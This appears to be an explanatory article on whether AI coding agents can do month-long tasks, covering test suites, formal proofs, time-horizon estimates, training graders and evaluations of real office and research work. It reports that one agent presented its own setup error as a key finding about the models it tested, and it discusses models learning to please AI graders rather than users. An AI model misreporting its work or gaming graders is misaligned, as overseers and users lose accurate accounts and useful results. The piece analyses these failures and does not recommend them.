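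It is also hard to tell whether a set of tests, whoever wrote them, covers the whole specification. One approach is to link each requirement to the code that implements it. *Finding links between gcc source code and the C Standard* (2025), also from Shape of Code, describes a C checker whose developers had linked every decision in its front end to the standard or to an internal note, with about 3,000 references to 1,300 requirements. The author, who estimates that the current standard would need about 2,700 references, asked several models to find some for GCC. An expert could use ChatGPT 5's results as a starting point, but in one case the author would have chosen only three of its six references.

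Machine-checked proofs go further than tests because they can cover every possible input, or every input up to a certain size. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Sometimes it had to fix bugs in a library first. One set of proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Proofs used to take far too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

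The proofs for the 123 libraries concern security properties, which are easier to state than everything a library should do. The same property, such as never reading memory that doesn't belong to the program, can apply to many programs. But every company has its own rule for calculating a customer's bill, and somebody has to write that rule down before an agent can prove that a program follows it.

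The person who writes the rule can also get it wrong. Suppose an agent has to prove that a sorting function always returns a list in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the computer will accept the proof. The rule must also require the result to contain exactly the same items as the original list. The full rule is still only a sentence or two, so a person can check it much more easily than a long program.

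## What these builds show about month-long tasks

Few projects have a conformance suite like test262, so for most projects the builds matter only if an agent that can work on a compiler for two weeks could do other long work just as well. Some researchers expect this, as long as the agent gets feedback when it goes wrong. Others think that a test suite turns one long task into thousands of short ones with immediate feedback. On that view, the builds are weak evidence of how agents would do on work that people have to judge, or that nobody can judge until months later.

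### A horizon of months

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Greenblatt, 2026), a post on the blog of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, makes a detailed case for long time horizons on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. Greenblatt tentatively estimated that, as of March, public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks, assuming the agent can spend about as much as a person would cost.

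He estimates that this horizon is about 20 times as long as the one on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be four times as long. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years. At that pace, a factor of 20 corresponds to about two and a half years of progress.

His evidence includes Carlini's compiler and two very large projects of his own that would take people 3 to 30 years. He thinks his agents did 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, with an hour or two of written guidance and some later reminders. One result came close to beating a closed-source program in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked features. He doesn't name the projects, so nobody else can check them. Also, METR's horizon counts only finished tasks, and the first six months of a ten-year project may well be the easiest.

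His explanation is that an agent with good tests can recover from its mistakes. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If it never checks its work, its chance of getting every step right is about 1 in 23,000. If tests catch every mistake and the agent retries each failed step, it finishes after about 1,010 attempts. An agent that always notices and repairs its mistakes could work on a task of any length.

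Greenblatt expected the 50% horizon on these tasks to reach years or decades by the end of 2026, but the 90% horizon to reach only hours or days. That combination is odd. On METR's curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours (about a year of work) and a 90% horizon of 10 hours would fail one in ten 10-hour tasks but finish more than a quarter of ten-year tasks. For such an agent, the kind of task matters much more than its length, so a single time horizon describes the agent poorly.

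Nobody seems to have measured horizons this long, but there are individual successes on that scale. Sumner thought Bun's port would have taken three engineers a year. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. The model started from an empty folder and coordinated over 1,000 sub-agents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days. The system boots on a laptop and has windows, an installer and drivers for the disk, keyboard and network. This is better evidence of planning than a port, because the model had to decide much of what to build. But a prototype has no fixed list of requirements, so it is hard to say how much of a real operating system the agents finished.

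### How long each worker has to stay

One reader of Greenblatt's post proposed measuring a project's length differently, by how long each person would have to stay for it to succeed if an unlimited supply of people took turns working on it. With a full set of tests and a reference implementation, a newcomer could pick a failing test, see what the original program does, fix the new program and leave. By this measure, the project might be only a few days long, even if it would take one person years.

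Greenblatt agreed that a horizon of a few days is reasonably likely for these tasks, and added that an AI with a one-week horizon of this kind might already speed up AI research a lot. METR's measure indicates what an agent can deliver, while the other indicates how much of a project a single worker has to understand at once.

The way the agents worked fits the second measure well. Matos gave his agent a fresh session for each feature of JSSE and found that long sessions went worse. Carlini's agents started every session in a new container with no memory and spent much of it getting oriented. His sixteen agents built the compiler in two weeks over nearly 2,000 sessions, which averaged less than three hours each, so no agent worked on it for two weeks in the way a person would.

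All sixteen agents got stuck on the Linux kernel when their work became a single task. They could fix the bugs but were mostly getting in each other's way, and a single agent might have got through the kernel slowly without GCC's help. The episode shows that parallel agents, like people, need separate problems. It supports the short-task reading less than it seems to, because it is weaker evidence about whether one agent can do a long task that nobody has divided.

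Early design choices are better evidence for the short-task reading. JSSE's agent kept adding features to a slow tree-walking interpreter for six weeks, and no test failed because of this design. A series of people who each worked on it for two days, with instructions to raise the pass rate, would probably have done the same. Matos had accepted the slowness, though, so we don't know whether the agent would have chosen better if he had asked for speed at the start. Gojiscript, whose builder reviewed every plan, used bytecode instead.

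Greenblatt also finds that the agents have poor taste and judgement, which limits the quality of their code even when the task is very well specified.

### Changes that affect the whole program

Not all of the work could be done by newcomers who each fix one test. When the agents divided Bun into crates, for example, they had to remove its circular dependencies, which requires considering the whole program because moving one piece can create a new circle somewhere else. The agents could evidently do a reorganisation of this size, but Sumner had decided that it was necessary and roughly what the result should look like. Agents carried out many large changes in these builds but came up with few of them. Stenström, too, told his agent when to restructure JustHTML.

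The last few percent of a test suite are also harder to divide among agents, because the fixes begin to interact. Suppose 1,000 tests fail for separate reasons, and half of all fixes break another test. The agents will need about 2,000 fixes. If nine in ten fixes break another test, they will need about 10,000, and if every fix does, they will never finish. A large, poorly designed program gets closer to that point with each new feature.

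Carlini's agents apparently came close to it, since new features and fixes kept breaking older ones. But JSSE and the TypeScript port got through this stretch and reached perfect scores, and the repairs to the compiler by Huang and colleagues lasted. The best argument against the short-task reading is that these agents kept programs of more than 100,000 lines consistent enough to finish. Strangers who each stay for two days tend to do badly at this. The tests helped here too, though, because an agent could usually see what it had broken before it committed a change.

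It isn't clear how firm the limit on Carlini's compiler was. Tom Adamczewski, who developed MirrorCode, said in an Epoch AI podcast that his impression was that Carlini stopped largely because of a gut feeling that progress had stalled. Adamczewski was very uncertain whether more tokens would have helped.

### Programs the models may already know

Languages with good conformance suites usually have several public implementations too, and the models were probably trained on them. This could explain why Carlini's compiler resembles LLVM. It also weakens the claim that the agents planned weeks of work, because they may have reproduced a plan from their training data.

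One reply is that agents have also rebuilt less familiar programs. Epoch AI's MirrorCode includes Pkl, a language that Apple released only in 2024, and Opus 4.7 copied it exactly or very nearly. So a model doesn't need decades of public code about a language to copy it. But Pkl's own code is public, and interpreters for new and old languages have much the same parts. A fairer test would use a kind of program that hardly anyone has published.

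Greenblatt's trials come somewhat closer. He says that the internet contained no results for some of his tasks, and one of the programs his agents competed against was closed-source, so the model had presumably never read its code. In a smaller example from *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the model had to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console, a task for which there seem to be no public instructions. The model read the code of two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob, and wrote six games on its first try. It learned to use an unfamiliar device, although the job was far shorter than a month.

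The objection is strongest for designing a program and much weaker for debugging it. When an agent works out why its own compiler breaks one file of the kernel, it can't be remembering the answer, because the faulty code didn't exist before. Most of the two weeks went into this kind of work. The builds are therefore decent evidence that agents can keep repairing a large new program, but poor evidence that they can design an unfamiliar one.

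### Graders in training

Tests also matter during training. AI companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. One common method compares each attempt's score with the average for all attempts at the task. If two of eight attempts succeed and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so the successes are 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing.

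A weak model may never finish a long task, but a large test suite can still give it a partial score. A compiler that passes 58% of the tests scores higher than one that passes 52%, even though neither is usable. Greenblatt points out that companies can train on easily checked tasks and that agents can later check their own work on them.

If good graders are scarce, agents might improve quickly at compilers and slowly at everything else. Even where a suite exists, training on month-long tasks is expensive. A single round of training on Carlini's compiler alone, with eight attempts, would cost about $160,000 at public prices. Greenblatt thinks it is generally impractical to train agents at the scale at which people use them, but that skills from smaller tasks might carry over without much difficulty.

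Companies can also make graders. ProgramGym built them from open-source projects, and training on the resulting tasks improved a small model's ProgramBench score. This works because an existing program supplies the right answers. A business plan or research proposal has no such program, so the grader is usually another AI model with a list of criteria, and the agent may learn to please that model instead of the user.

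Some users think this has already happened. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, but has great trouble working out what the user wants. This is one commentator's impression and doesn't establish how OpenAI trained the model. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, is unsure how far to trust AI models with qualitative judgements. He sees more promise in strict automatic checks and human graders.

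New graders may help less than hoped. Greenblatt compares three groups of tasks: those an agent can check for itself, those only its trainers can check, and those that are hard for anyone to check. He thinks performance drops most between the first two. If so, agents benefit mostly from having the tests while they work, which a grader used only in training can't provide. He gives no measurements for this comparison, but his view fits the contrast between MirrorCode, where agents could run most of the tests, and ProgramBench, where they couldn't.

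### Does the skill carry over?

The shortage of graders would matter less if practice on compilers also made agents better at other long work, but there is little evidence that it does. ProgramGym's gain came on tasks very similar to the training tasks. For a more distant example, Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, while Fable 5.1 scored 27.6%. Anthropic says the new model is better at controlling robots even on tasks it was never explicitly trained for. That looks like transfer, but we can't tell from the two scores which part of the training was responsible.

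When a model improves on a hidden benchmark, according to Burnham, it is hard to tell whether its skills are general or the company bought a training environment that happens to resemble the benchmark. A clean experiment would train two copies of one model, only one of them on long coding tasks, and then compare them on long tasks of another kind. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Greenblatt doubts that taste in one field currently carries over well to another. He suspects that in fields with little reinforcement learning, taste improves mainly through pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and that this progress is two or three times slower than AI progress overall.

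### Work that people judge

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the October round had 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. People graded the results by the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. Every output would have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it.

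The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A test suite would be unlikely to catch this mistake, because the code ran and the numbers were correct. The agent would have had to notice that the result was suspicious.

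*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that six models, including the two newest, still did not meet the employee standard on any of the tasks. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. Models with similar benchmark scores can therefore differ a lot at real work. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a serious problem for an agent that has to judge its own work without a test suite, because it will stop improving that work too early.

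The contrast with the builds is a little unfair to the models. Epoch removed a basic chart task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so the test partly selects for what models can't yet do. Many of the builds would also fail a professional standard. Regehr thought compiler experts wouldn't find Carlini's compiler useful even as a prototype. Still, none of Epoch's tasks seems to be anywhere near as long as writing a compiler, so length can't be the main reason the models failed them.

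The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a June benchmark of longer office projects in which an agent has to piece together several weeks' work from thousands of emails, chat messages and data files. Claude Fable 5 came first but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. Strong models usually handled the obvious requirements but missed details that depended on combining several sources.

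OpenAI's figures for its own researchers' work lie between these extremes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided, up from 23% and 13% in March. If we treat the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks, METR's curve gives a 50% horizon of about two and a half hours and an 80% horizon of about 17 minutes. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the software that serves models to users, so coding tasks are not necessarily easy for agents.

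Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that horizon charts badly overstate what AI can do. Naam puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and calculates that extrapolating from METR's tasks gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled people, while a specialist who knows the field may be up to ten times as fast. If specialists are ten times as fast, a factor of three or four remains, which is close to Greenblatt's estimate that horizons on AI companies' internal tasks are two or three times shorter than on METR's. Naam thinks the gap is growing quickly, whereas Greenblatt saw no sign of that in spring. They agree more than their headlines suggest, because Greenblatt's horizons of months apply only to tasks that can be checked easily and reliably.

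The results of some work can't be checked until the end. In another trial in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the model had to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments plan to fund. It then read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. The model could check whether it had read an agenda correctly, but only customers can show whether the idea was good, and the year has barely begun.
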